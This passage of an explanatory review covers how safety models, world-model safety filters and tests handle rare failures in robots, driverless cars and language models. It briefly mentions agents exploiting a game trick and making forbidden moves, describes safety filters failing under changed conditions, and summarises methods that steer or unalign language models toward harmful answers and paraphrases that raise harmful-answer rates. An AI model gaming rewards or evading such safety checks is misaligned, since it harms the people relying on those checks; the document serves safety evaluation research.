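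| Wan 2.1 (written instructions) | 58% | 87.2% |

All six configurations that took motor commands showed fewer than half of the failures. Further training on mostly successful recordings made the smaller DreamDojo much better at normal tasks but halved the share of failures it showed. The larger DreamDojo was no better at showing failures.

These scores are rough because the percentages come from only about 40 test cases per model, and some don't measure quite what they appear to. The larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of normal tasks before its extra training, so it is unlikely to have shown real success in 87% of the failing ones. More likely, the altered commands made little difference to its videos. Wan 2.1 has the best score for failures, but it also failed at 42% of the normal tasks, and a model that often shows failure will sometimes be right by chance. To establish whether a model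 can distinguish successful actions from failing ones, a test has to compare its predictions for both from the same starting point.

### When each situation has only one action

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind MBHI) gives a simple argument for why ordinary training data allow a model to ignore the action. If the recordings contain only one action for each situation, then for any model that predicts outcomes from the situation and the action, a simpler model that uses only the situation fits the recordings equally well. For example, if the delivery robot always takes the lift, a model that predicts a safe arrival whatever the robot does at the stairwell fits the log perfectly.

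The argument shows only that a model can ignore the action. A neural network may apply what it has learned from other situations, and the generalisation hypothesis relies on this.

Training penalises a model for ignoring the action if the data contain two actions from the same situation, one that succeeds and one that fails. A common training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that ignores the action must predict the same chance of success for both actions. Its total loss is lowest when that chance is 50%, at 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that predicts a 90% chance of success for the action that succeeds and 10% for the one that fails has a total loss of about 0.21.

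### Altering successful runs

Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, produces such pairs in four steps:

1. It takes a recorded success and finds the moments when the robot approaches, grasps, carries and places the object.
2. It keeps the commands unchanged up to one of these moments, then alters them in one of MiraBench's six ways, at several levels of severity.
3. A simulator or a physical robot executes the altered commands, and the label records what actually happened.
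4. The researchers train the world model further on the failures, the altered runs that still succeeded and the original data.

The third step matters because many altered runs succeed. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks, applying six alterations at five severities to 27 demonstrations gave 810 runs, and only 242 failed. In the test data, releasing the object early caused 21 failures in 56 runs at a severity of 0.4 and 40 at full severity. The carry-slip alteration caused only five failures at full severity. MiraBench infers the outcomes of its altered commands from basic physics, which is riskier.

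The researchers applied CureWM to Cosmos Policy, a model that chooses a robot's actions, predicts the resulting images, and estimates a value that should be high if the task will succeed. They counted a prediction as optimistic if the value for a failing run was above 0.5, and as a false alarm if the value for a successful run was 0.5 or less. The test used 484 failures and 1,196 successes, all from altered runs they had kept out of the additional training data.

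| Measure on LIBERO-Goal | More training on the original data | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about failing runs | 79.5% | 30.2% |
| False alarms on successful runs | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Average value of successes minus that of failures | 0.003 | 0.282 |
| AUROC | 0.495 | 0.743 |

The model in the middle column could not distinguish failures from successes at all, although 300 of its 2,000 training recordings were failures. Training it on these failures more often barely helped. Its optimism was still 78.3%, so the scarcity of failures alone can't explain it.

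CureWM greatly improved discrimination but caused more false alarms. In the researchers' breakdown, about 70% of the extra false alarms came from successful runs with a tilted wrist. The model seems to have learned that a tilted wrist is dangerous without learning how much tilt is too much.

Almost all of the improvement came from weak grips, early releases and tilted wrists, which each had 56 to 67 examples in the additional training data. The other three kinds of failure had 7 to 32 examples each, and their AUROC hardly changed, although it was already 0.88 for overshooting. This suggests that the number of examples matters, but some kinds of failure may also be harder to predict.

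In these tests, the generalisation hypothesis held for some kinds of failure missing from the additional data but not for others. When Xu and colleagues removed weak grips from the data, optimism about weak grips still fell on one of two groups of runs, from 60% to 24% in one trained model and to 40% in another. When they removed tilted wrists, optimism about tilted wrists rose from 58% to 70% in both models on the same group.

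The headline figure of 30.2% comes from the best of four separately trained models. The other three had 37.6%, 40.9% and 43.0%, and the average of all four is 37.9%. Every result is far below the original 79.5%, so the improvement is real, but its size varies considerably between training runs. Most of the test runs also started from demonstrations in the original training data. On the 53 failures that started from other demonstrations, optimism fell from 28% to 11%, but those failures came from only three demonstrations.

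### Equal numbers of failures, different lessons

In their most informative experiment, Xu and colleagues compared two sources of failures. They produced 140 counterfactual failures by altering successful runs, and collected another 140 failures by running the robot's own policy until it failed often enough. Both sets had the same number of failures from each task, and the researchers used the same 580 successful altered runs and the same amount of training with each set.

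| Training data | Optimism | Average value of failing runs | Average value of successful runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With 140 on-policy failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With 140 counterfactual failures | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The on-policy failures lowered the value of failing runs by 0.049 and that of successful runs by 0.038, so they mostly lowered the model's value estimates across the board. The counterfactual failures lowered the value of failing runs by 0.131 and that of successful runs by only 0.010.

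The one-action argument may explain this. Only 69 of the 140 on-policy failures had a recorded success from the same starting state, and in all 69 pairs the actions differed from the first step. When two runs differ throughout, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure. A counterfactual failure matches its successful partner up to the alteration, so the cause must lie at or after that point.

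However, the test favours the counterfactual failures, because all 484 test failures came from the same six alterations as the training examples. A test on the policy's own failures might give a different result. The failures from the two sources also differ in type and timing, and Xu and colleagues do not conclude that on-policy failures are useless in general.

Counterfactual failures also took far fewer runs to collect. The policy needed 8,000 episodes to produce 238 failures, about one in 34, while about three in ten altered runs failed. A better policy would need even more episodes per failure, as with the human overseer in Pong, but its successes could still be altered to produce failures. This weakens the scarcity hypothesis for any designer who can execute altered runs. Altering runs doesn't reduce the number of accidents, because each counterfactual failure is a real accident unless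 it happens in a simulator.

The altered runs that succeeded also seem useful. Optimism was 43% to 49% in two models trained without them and 30% to 43% in the four trained with them. These runs may help the model learn where harmless variation ends, but the ranges nearly touch, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Labelling all the altered runs as failures, including the successful ones, reduced the gap from 0.282 to 0.103.

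### Pessimism without knowledge

On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, CureWM's optimism was only 2.5%, but the model also gave a low value to 99.4% of the successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.493, no better than chance. The model trained only on the original data had nearly the same figures, so CureWM's low optimism did not come from learning about failure.

Discounting probably explains this. In training, a success counts for less the further away it is, by a factor of 0.99 per step. Even a guaranteed success more than 69 steps away therefore has a value below 0.5, and a fixed cut-off at 0.5 marks it as a failure. A safety model can also reach 0% optimism by predicting failure everywhere, as the conservative critic in the car simulations nearly did.

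Better predictions also do not guarantee better control. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, training with altered grasping runs made the model's values more sensitive to changes in the action. But the robot then opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a double door in 23, down from 30. Cosmos Policy learns to choose actions from the same recordings, so it had partly learned to imitate failed actions. When the researchers prevented this, it opened the drawer 20 times and closed the door every time. Training that also included altered drawer and door runs raised the AUROC on held-out runs from 0.634 to 0.839, and the robot opened the drawer 25 times and closed the door 26 times.

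### Dropping real cups

Xu and colleagues also tested CureWM on a physical robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They altered 40 successful demonstrations to make 140 new runs, 107 of which failed. Because the world model, Ctrl-World, generates video but no value estimate, they counted a prediction as optimistic if its final image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure on a numerical measure of image similarity.

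In one failing run, the robot released the cup too early. The model trained only on successes predicted that the robot would keep holding it, while CureWM correctly predicted the release. Over two evaluations with 30 failing runs in total, the number of optimistic predictions fell from 27 to 10. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.90 when the researchers judged each prediction by its distance from the recorded success.

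The similarity measure probably overstates the models' optimism. Three people who watched videos from the first evaluation judged 8 of the original model's 15 predictions to be successes, compared with 13 under the measure. For CureWM, the counts were 0 and 6, so it did better by both methods.

CureWM also had 145 training recordings here, compared with 31 for the model trained only on successes. Adding 24 successful altered runs to the smaller set did not reduce optimism in the first evaluation, which suggests that the failures made CureWM less optimistic, but the amounts of data were still unequal. Predictions about picking up a cube improved after training with cube failures but not after training with cup failures.

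### Failures imagined from successes

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. The researchers fine-tuned their world model, Prophet, only on successful demonstrations from the BRIDGE robot dataset, but it still generated realistic failures, such as a gripper that stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it.

The two findings are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues show examples of imagined failures but not how often Prophet predicts success for an action that fails. A model that wrongly predicted success for 80% of failures would still predict the other 20% correctly, enough to fill a page of examples. The kind of failure may also matter. If a gripper stops short of a carrot, an accurate video of the arm's movement shows that it missed. But a weak grip looks almost the same as a firm one until the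 object falls, so predicting the fall requires some modeling of contact and friction.

Prophet's broad training may also help. Before fine-tuning, it trained on more than 31 million sampled trajectories from many different robots, some of which may have included failures or clumsy movements. For the LIBERO version, the researchers added runs generated by an imperfect policy, so failures there are less surprising. But broad training does not guarantee that a model will predict failures correctly. Ctrl-World had also trained on a large and varied robot dataset, and after adapting to successful cup runs it made success-like predictions for 65 of 71 verified failures.

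Indirect evidence suggests that Prophet distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues trained robot policies inside it, with another AI model judging each imagined run as a success or a failure. The training favours runs that score above their group's average, so a policy would have learned nothing from a group in which every imagined run succeeded. On a physical robot, one policy's success rate rose from 52% to 82% after this training, and two others gained 25 and 28 percentage points.

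Zhang and colleagues also report that the people who recorded the demonstrations sometimes adjusted an object's position during a run, and that Prophet occasionally predicts similar adjustments. The researchers present this as a sign of how faithfully the model learned the recordings. It would be a problem in a safety model, which may predict that an object moves to where the robot needs it when no one is there to move it. Testing Prophet on verified counterfactual failures like those of Xu and colleagues could settle whether its predictions are optimistic.

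### Moving a failure into a new scene

If a world model can learn from a few failures, it might be able to generate more examples of them, much as developers of driverless cars simulate rare events. Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, tried this with a two-armed robot that picks up reels of electronic parts, passes them from one arm to the other and stacks them. The researchers had 66 real training episodes, 29 of which contained failures.

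FailureGen takes the robot's movement from a recorded failure and inserts it into a successful recording at the corresponding moment. A world model fine-tuned on the same successes and failures then generates a video of what would happen. In one example, the movement came from a run in which the robot dropped a reel outside a bin, and the generated video showed a different reel falling onto the table. The researchers selected 75 clips that showed a failure from 108 attempts. They labeled each clip by what it shows, because six showed a different failure from the intended one.

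They then trained a failure detector with and without the generated clips and tested it on real recordings from a separate session:

| Training data | Failures detected | Failure-free episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real episodes only (better of two versions) | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real episodes and 75 generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

The detector improved on both measures, so it did not simply raise more alarms. However, the difference is only five failures and five episodes, and the two versions also differed in the number of training updates and failure-free examples. In a follow-up on three other tasks with two detectors, the generated clips improved accuracy in five of the six task-detector combinations and left it unchanged in the sixth. On the hardest task, placing a vial and a test tube in a rack, the larger detector still recognised only 48% of failures.

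The 75 clips reuse movements from 23 real failures, with different objects and in different places. This variety helps a detector separate the accident from its background. However, the clips cannot show a kind of accident that nobody has recorded, and if the world model is wrong about how reels fall, the clips will be wrong too. The detector's task is also easier than a safety critic's, because a detector only has to recognise a failure that is already happening.

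### Safety filters under wrong predictions

A safety filter has to act before the failure, and a world model's optimism can delay it. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, studied several filters that depend on world models. The simplest, LatentSafe, condenses camera images into an internal state and uses a classifier to give each state a safety margin, which is negative for failures. A safety critic then learns, inside the world model, the worst margin that the robot will reach even if it does its best to stay safe:

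V(state) = max over policies of (min over future steps of the margin)

If V is negative, the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state. If V for that state is at or below a threshold, a cautious safety policy takes over. If the world model is wrong about the next state, or if the critic learned from wrong predictions, the filter may switch to the safety policy too late.

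UNISafe adds a check for unfamiliar situations by treating a state as unsafe if several predictors disagree too much. The earlier example of five cost predictors trained on the same harmless data suggested how this check could fail, and Cao and Bansal demonstrate the failure. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car. After training, they added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Inside the zone, the predictors kept agreeing although they were all wrong, and the car hit an obstacle.

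A third filter, ACoFi, compares the critic's estimate with the target used to train it. It also failed to prevent the collision, because a critic that learned from an inaccurate world model can agree with its target even when both are wrong.

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the robot's cameras show one step later. It uses recent errors to draw a region around the next predicted state and acts on the lowest value of V in that region. The region starts large and then adapts to a target the designers set for how often the real state may fall outside it, such as 20%. When the state falls outside, the filter lowers a working error rate by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the region, and it raises the rate by 0.01 when the state stays inside. These adjustments balance when one state in five falls outside. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once and the car turned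 away in time.

Their guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the region's size, so it doesn't directly limit accidents. The filter also can't react until it observes an error. That is soon enough on a slippery surface with an obstacle some distance ahead, but it would be too late for the delivery robot at a lift-shaft door, where the world model may predict everything correctly until the robot rolls over the edge.

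In a simulated task where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, the new filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions and a success rate similar to the others'. When the researchers disturbed the model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it treated so many states as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled and never finished the task.

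They also tested the filters on a physical arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying 20 failed and 20 successful runs under each of three conditions. When the camera images were delayed, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. When the researchers jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented almost no failures, while UNISafe did well because it detected that the movement was unfamiliar.

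All of these systems had many failures to learn from. The training data for the vase task contained 1,286 failed runs out of 3,000, and 150 of the 500 tomato runs had failed. The filters still went wrong when conditions changed, so training on many failures does not protect a robot in situations those failures do not cover.

### Paying for failures in advance

These filters learn from failures collected before the robot is deployed. *SafeDojo* (2026) collects them in simulation, with 750 collisions and 750 collision-free runs for each set of tasks, and uses no unsafe data from the physical robot. A small safety model learns to predict contact with obstacles, and a policy then trains inside a world model with this prediction as its cost. On held-out data, the safety model had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.97. The policy completed 53% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for the best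 alternative. With obstacles in new positions, this lead shrank to about 0.1 percentage points.

A smaller test suggests that the current state and planned action were a better guide to danger than the predicted future alone. On one task, the policy succeeded safely 48% of the time when it estimated reward and cost from the current state and planned action, and 36% of the time when it estimated them from only the predicted future. *SafeDojo* does not report how well its predicted risks are calibrated. Half of the training runs contained a collision, so these risks may well be too high for a policy that collides less often.

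In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) train a safety critic for a physical robot on recorded failures and recoveries before the robot starts to practise. The critic estimates both the risk of an action and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over. The researchers set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs and kept them fixed while the robot learned.

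They tested this on a robot that learned to plug in a USB connector, in three separate sessions of three hours for each method:

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety filter (SERL) | 56 | 71% |
| Filter using an ordinary safety critic (SQRL) | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, using predicted risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, using risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The full version of SEVI had 41 fewer unsafe events per session than learning without a filter. But the thresholds alone required 50 failures, and the critic needed additional ones, so in a single session the method uses more failures than it prevents. It can still be worthwhile because engineers can choose when and how the early failures happen, and may be able to reuse the critic in later sessions.

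Shithil and Liu are among the few who report calibration. On the USB task, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.07 for SEVI and 0.38 for a group of ordinary critics. With distracting objects and different cable layouts, SEVI's gap rose only to 0.09, but the share of unsafe runs it detected fell from 82% to 57%, which means it missed more than twice as many failures.

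## Measuring a system that almost never fails

Engineers need failures to check a safety model as well as to train it. A test without any failures provides little information about calibration and none about discrimination, because there are no failing cases to compare with the safe ones.

Testers need more episodes to measure an agent's failure rate as the agent improves. A count of k independent failures has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so measuring the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures. That means 2,000 episodes for an agent that fails once in 20, and a million for one that fails once in 10,000.

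### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes would still have a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without failing, and one that fails on average once in 3,000 would have a 37% chance. A single failure in the 3,000 episodes would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

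A record with no failures is weak evidence that a safety model is accurate. Suppose the model estimates the risk of failure at 0.01% per episode, but the true risk is 0.03%. Over 3,000 episodes, the model predicts 0.3 failures, while the true expected number is 0.9. Even at the true risk, a test of that length has a 41% chance of showing no failures, which would make the model appear accurate.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a car company that thinks one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company needs an accident rate below one in 100 million miles, and according to the paper, testing this would take at least that many miles. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit takes 300 million miles without an accident.

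### When conditions change

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Suppose the delivery robot makes 3,000 trips in 30 days without falling, and it would fall only in icy weather. Trips on the same day share the same weather, so for this danger the test contains 30 trials instead of 3,000. The upper bound on the share of dangerous days is about 10%.

Even with independent trials, the result holds only for the mix of situations in the test. Suppose the robot never falls indoors, but one trip in 1,000 involves a detour over the icy ramp, where it falls half the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, and it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trips without a fall. If building work then raises the share of trips with detours to 5%, the same robot's failure rate becomes 2.5%, which is 25 times the upper bound from the test.

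If the robot keeps learning, its old record describes a different agent. For example, the Pong agent's chance of making a forbidden move kept fluctuating long after it had mastered the game.

### Searching for failures with a weaker agent

Most episodes in random testing cover easy situations. Uesato and colleagues instead chose their tests using a failure predictor, a safety model they trained to estimate the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They tested two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall; the starting condition was the shape of the track. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell; the starting condition was its initial pose.

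A typical fully trained humanoid agent fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, so its own failures could hardly train a predictor. The researchers used the failures of its earlier, weaker versions:

1. While the agent was learning, they recorded each starting condition, whether the agent failed, and how far training had progressed.
2. They trained a network to predict failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.
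3. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of random starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. They repeated this with new batches until the agent failed.

| Agent | Median episodes to a failure, random testing | Median episodes, guided search | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

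The search was 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid, measured in hours and including the time to train the predictor. The humanoid trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a random test of that length would have had a 6% to 7% chance of finding no failures.

The researchers also tried replaying starting conditions that had led to failures during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the humanoid, and it found none for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle those starts. Old failures may help an agent remember what is dangerous, but they are a poor test of an agent that has trained on them.

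The search relies on weak and strong agents failing in related situations. In the simplest case, the risk is a product of two factors:

risk = difficulty of the start × weakness of the agent

If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many examples of difficult starts. The predictor can badly misjudge the second factor without changing which start ranks first, so the search needs a predictor that ranks starts well, even if it is poorly calibrated.

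The assumption does not hold if the agent starts failing in new ways as it improves. The Road Runner agent discovered its trick only late in training, so a predictor trained on earlier versions would probably have missed it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough when the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions.

A data-efficient agent also gives the predictor fewer failures to learn from. Its designers can compensate by saving early copies of the agent and letting them fail in a simulator, where accidents do little harm.

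### Turning chosen tests into a failure rate

If testers deliberately choose dangerous situations, the share of tests that fail will be far higher than the failure rate in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

weight = share of the situation in ordinary use / share of the situation in the test

The figures below are invented for the delivery robot, with 1,000 test trips split equally between two situations.

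| | Dry floor | Wet ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary trips | 99% | 1% |
| True risk of a fall | 0.01% | 10% |
| Test trips | 500 | 500 |
| Expected falls in the test | 0.05 | 50 |
| Weight of each fall | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 |

The true overall rate is 0.11%. In 1,000 ordinary trips, the robot would fall 1.1 times on average, and a third of such tests would contain no fall. In the split test, each of the 50 falls on the wet ramp has a weight of 0.02, so together they count as one fall in 1,000 trips, which gives an estimate of 0.10%.

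The missing 0.01 percentage points come from falls on dry floors, and the test will probably not include any. If one does happen, it counts as 1.98 falls and raises the estimate to about 0.30%. The method is right on average, but when testers neglect a situation that can cause failures, most of their estimates will be slightly too low and a few will be much too high.

Uesato and colleagues proved that a test is most precise when testers choose situations in proportion to their ordinary frequency times the square root of their risk. In the example, this puts 24% of the trips on the wet ramp and 76% on dry floors. The result is as precise as one from about six times as many ordinary trips. Since nobody knows the true risks, the researchers use the failure predictor's estimates instead. A bad predictor makes the test less efficient, but the estimated failure rate is still right on average as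 long as every situation that can cause failures has some chance of being chosen.

They counted an estimate as good if it was within a factor of three of the true rate. To achieve this 95% of the time for the car, guided testing needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, guided testing needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000. Getting a usable estimate of the humanoid's failure rate took about 450 times as many episodes as finding a single failure.

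In another experiment, they looked for the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version they chose using guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one they chose using random testing.

Researchers need to know how often each situation occurs in ordinary use to calculate the weights. They set these frequencies themselves in a simulator, but nobody knows exactly how often a car on a public road will meet a badly marked lane closure.

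### Driverless cars and the curse of rarity

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022 preprint, published 2024), Liu and Feng argue that the main obstacle to safe driverless cars is the combination of how rare dangerous events are and how many dimensions driving situations have, such as the road layout, the weather and the movements of everyone nearby. Just 20 features with two possible values each give about a million combinations. A crash in one of them may reveal little about the others, so engineers can have enormous amounts of data and still have very few examples of any particular danger. Liu and Feng compare this to detecting a rare disease.

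A graded measure of danger can provide more information from ordinary driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive and estimates how often it would fall below a safety threshold in normal traffic. Near misses then count as evidence, much as a shrinking stability margin does in SafeOpt. This works less well for a car that drives into an empty construction site, because the time to collision may stay long until a worker steps out.

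Another approach is to focus training on the critical moments. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car they were testing. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then used importance weights to correct the results for the unusually aggressive traffic. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, but the results still depend on how well the simulated traffic represents real roads, including dangers the designers did not think of.

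Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, also uses a world model to simulate events that its cars almost never meet. When it presented the model in February 2026, its examples included a tornado and an elephant on the road. Simulating such scenes can expose weaknesses before a car encounters them in reality, but realistic images do not show that the predicted outcomes are right. The robot world models that predicted success for failing actions also produced convincing videos.

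### What an average crash rate leaves out

Waymo has much more evidence from real use than any robot discussed so far. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Over so many miles, this is strong evidence that the cars are safer on average where they drive.

This record is much weaker evidence about uncommon situations. Suppose a car has 16% of the human crash rate on 99.9% of its miles and 20 times the human rate on the remaining 0.1%. Its overall rate is then 0.999 × 0.16 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.18 of the human rate, which is also 82% fewer crashes. These numbers are invented, but they show that a car can have an excellent average over 270 million miles and still perform very poorly on 270,000 of them. Even a type of accident that never happened in 270 million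 miles could happen as often as once every 90 million, by the rule of three. That calculation also assumes that the software and the roads stayed the same, but both changed along the way.

A weakness of this kind became public in November 2026. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. A separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on another freeway. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety.

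Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), but it continued to drive on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one did not yet have a fix.

Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. The crash analysis measures harm, while the regulator responded to exposure, which includes dangerous acts that hurt nobody. When accidents are rare, exposure is more informative because there is more of it to measure. But measuring exposure requires someone to decide in advance what counts as dangerous.

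Technopolis News reports that the incursions continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents on May 18. Waymo already had its world model for rare events by then. The model did not prevent these incursions, although it may have prevented others.

The suspension now limits Waymo's evidence on whether a new correction works. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1% of the closures they encounter, the company would need about 300 independent encounters in which the car stays out. Its cars have no such encounters on freeways while they are kept off them, just as the delivery robot has none with stairs. Waymo can stage closures on a test track or simulate them, but 300 runs past the same row of cones would be much weaker evidence than 300 different closures.

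### Rare outputs of language models

Language models have so many users that even rare failures are bound to occur. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day, but a test of 10,000 messages would have only about a 1% chance of finding it.

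Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of this problem. They fed small language models random text, such as Python code or Spanish words, and asked how often a particular token, a word or part of one, would come next. They used 4.3 billion random inputs per case to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

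Two of the methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs that made the target token more likely and then weighting the results to correct for this. Without looking for failures, another method split the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent. Both approaches outperformed random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

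Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that need no examples of failure, because searching for one is sometimes hopeless. Suppose a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular output, but testers can easily calculate the output's probability by treating the scrambled result as random. In principle, they can therefore estimate how often a failure occurs even when they can't find an example of it.

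The ranking of the methods depends on how they are scored. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a safety team would not know.

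Parulekar and Liu tested a method that approaches a rare event in stages. If 10% of the samples pass each of six successive stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, even though passing any one stage is not rare. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was the most accurate on two of three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the method that recombined activations did better because it tended to overestimate.

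Even the reference probabilities were based on few failures. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples, so the reference has a standard error of about 48%. The models in both studies had at most four layers, and the "failure" was a single harmless token, so the accuracy may not carry over to harmful answers from large models.

### Sampling from an unsafe version

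The idea of learning from a weaker agent also works for whole answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations towards harmful answers. The method samples answers from this version and weights each one by how likely it is under the original model relative to the unsafe one. Suppose 250 of 500 answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000.

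The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The unsafe versions needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as brute-force sampling to give similar estimates. However, the comparison left out requests that drew no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so it is weak evidence about the rarest failures.

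Angell and colleagues found that small differences in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. They generated 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of almost every request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated probability rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst paraphrase. The lower figure is too small to check with their data, but the higher one is easy to confirm by sampling. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently.

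For much rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues adjust the model's weights until the event becomes common (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). Their method needs no examples of the event, only a graded signal that shows which changes bring it closer. They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2.

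For a group of events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the computation used to adjust the model. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true value. This is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to check whether a predicted risk is off by a factor of five.

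Liu and colleagues redistribute sampling effort while the model is writing, without changing the model itself. Suppose the model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and after a few sentences two of them seem to be heading towards a harmful answer. The method continues 50 copies drawn from those two and 50 drawn from the other 98. Each group's total weight is divided equally among its copies, so each risky copy has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 and each of the others has 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five risky copies and none of the others end in a harmful answer, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

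The estimate is provably right on average, however the method groups the unfinished answers. A poor guess about which answers are risky only makes the estimate less precise. A badly calibrated safety model can therefore help produce an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, as in the search for humanoid failures.

Real examples of failure are still valuable for seeing what typical failures look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour has occurred often enough and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. If the behaviour occurs once in a billion answers, collecting the examples would take billions of samples.

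### From small tests to millions of users

A developer can also extrapolate from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if no sampled answer was harmful. It then measures how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. The paper models the negative logarithm of the highest probability as shrinking by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

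The following example, with invented probabilities, uses a factor of two:

| Number of queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
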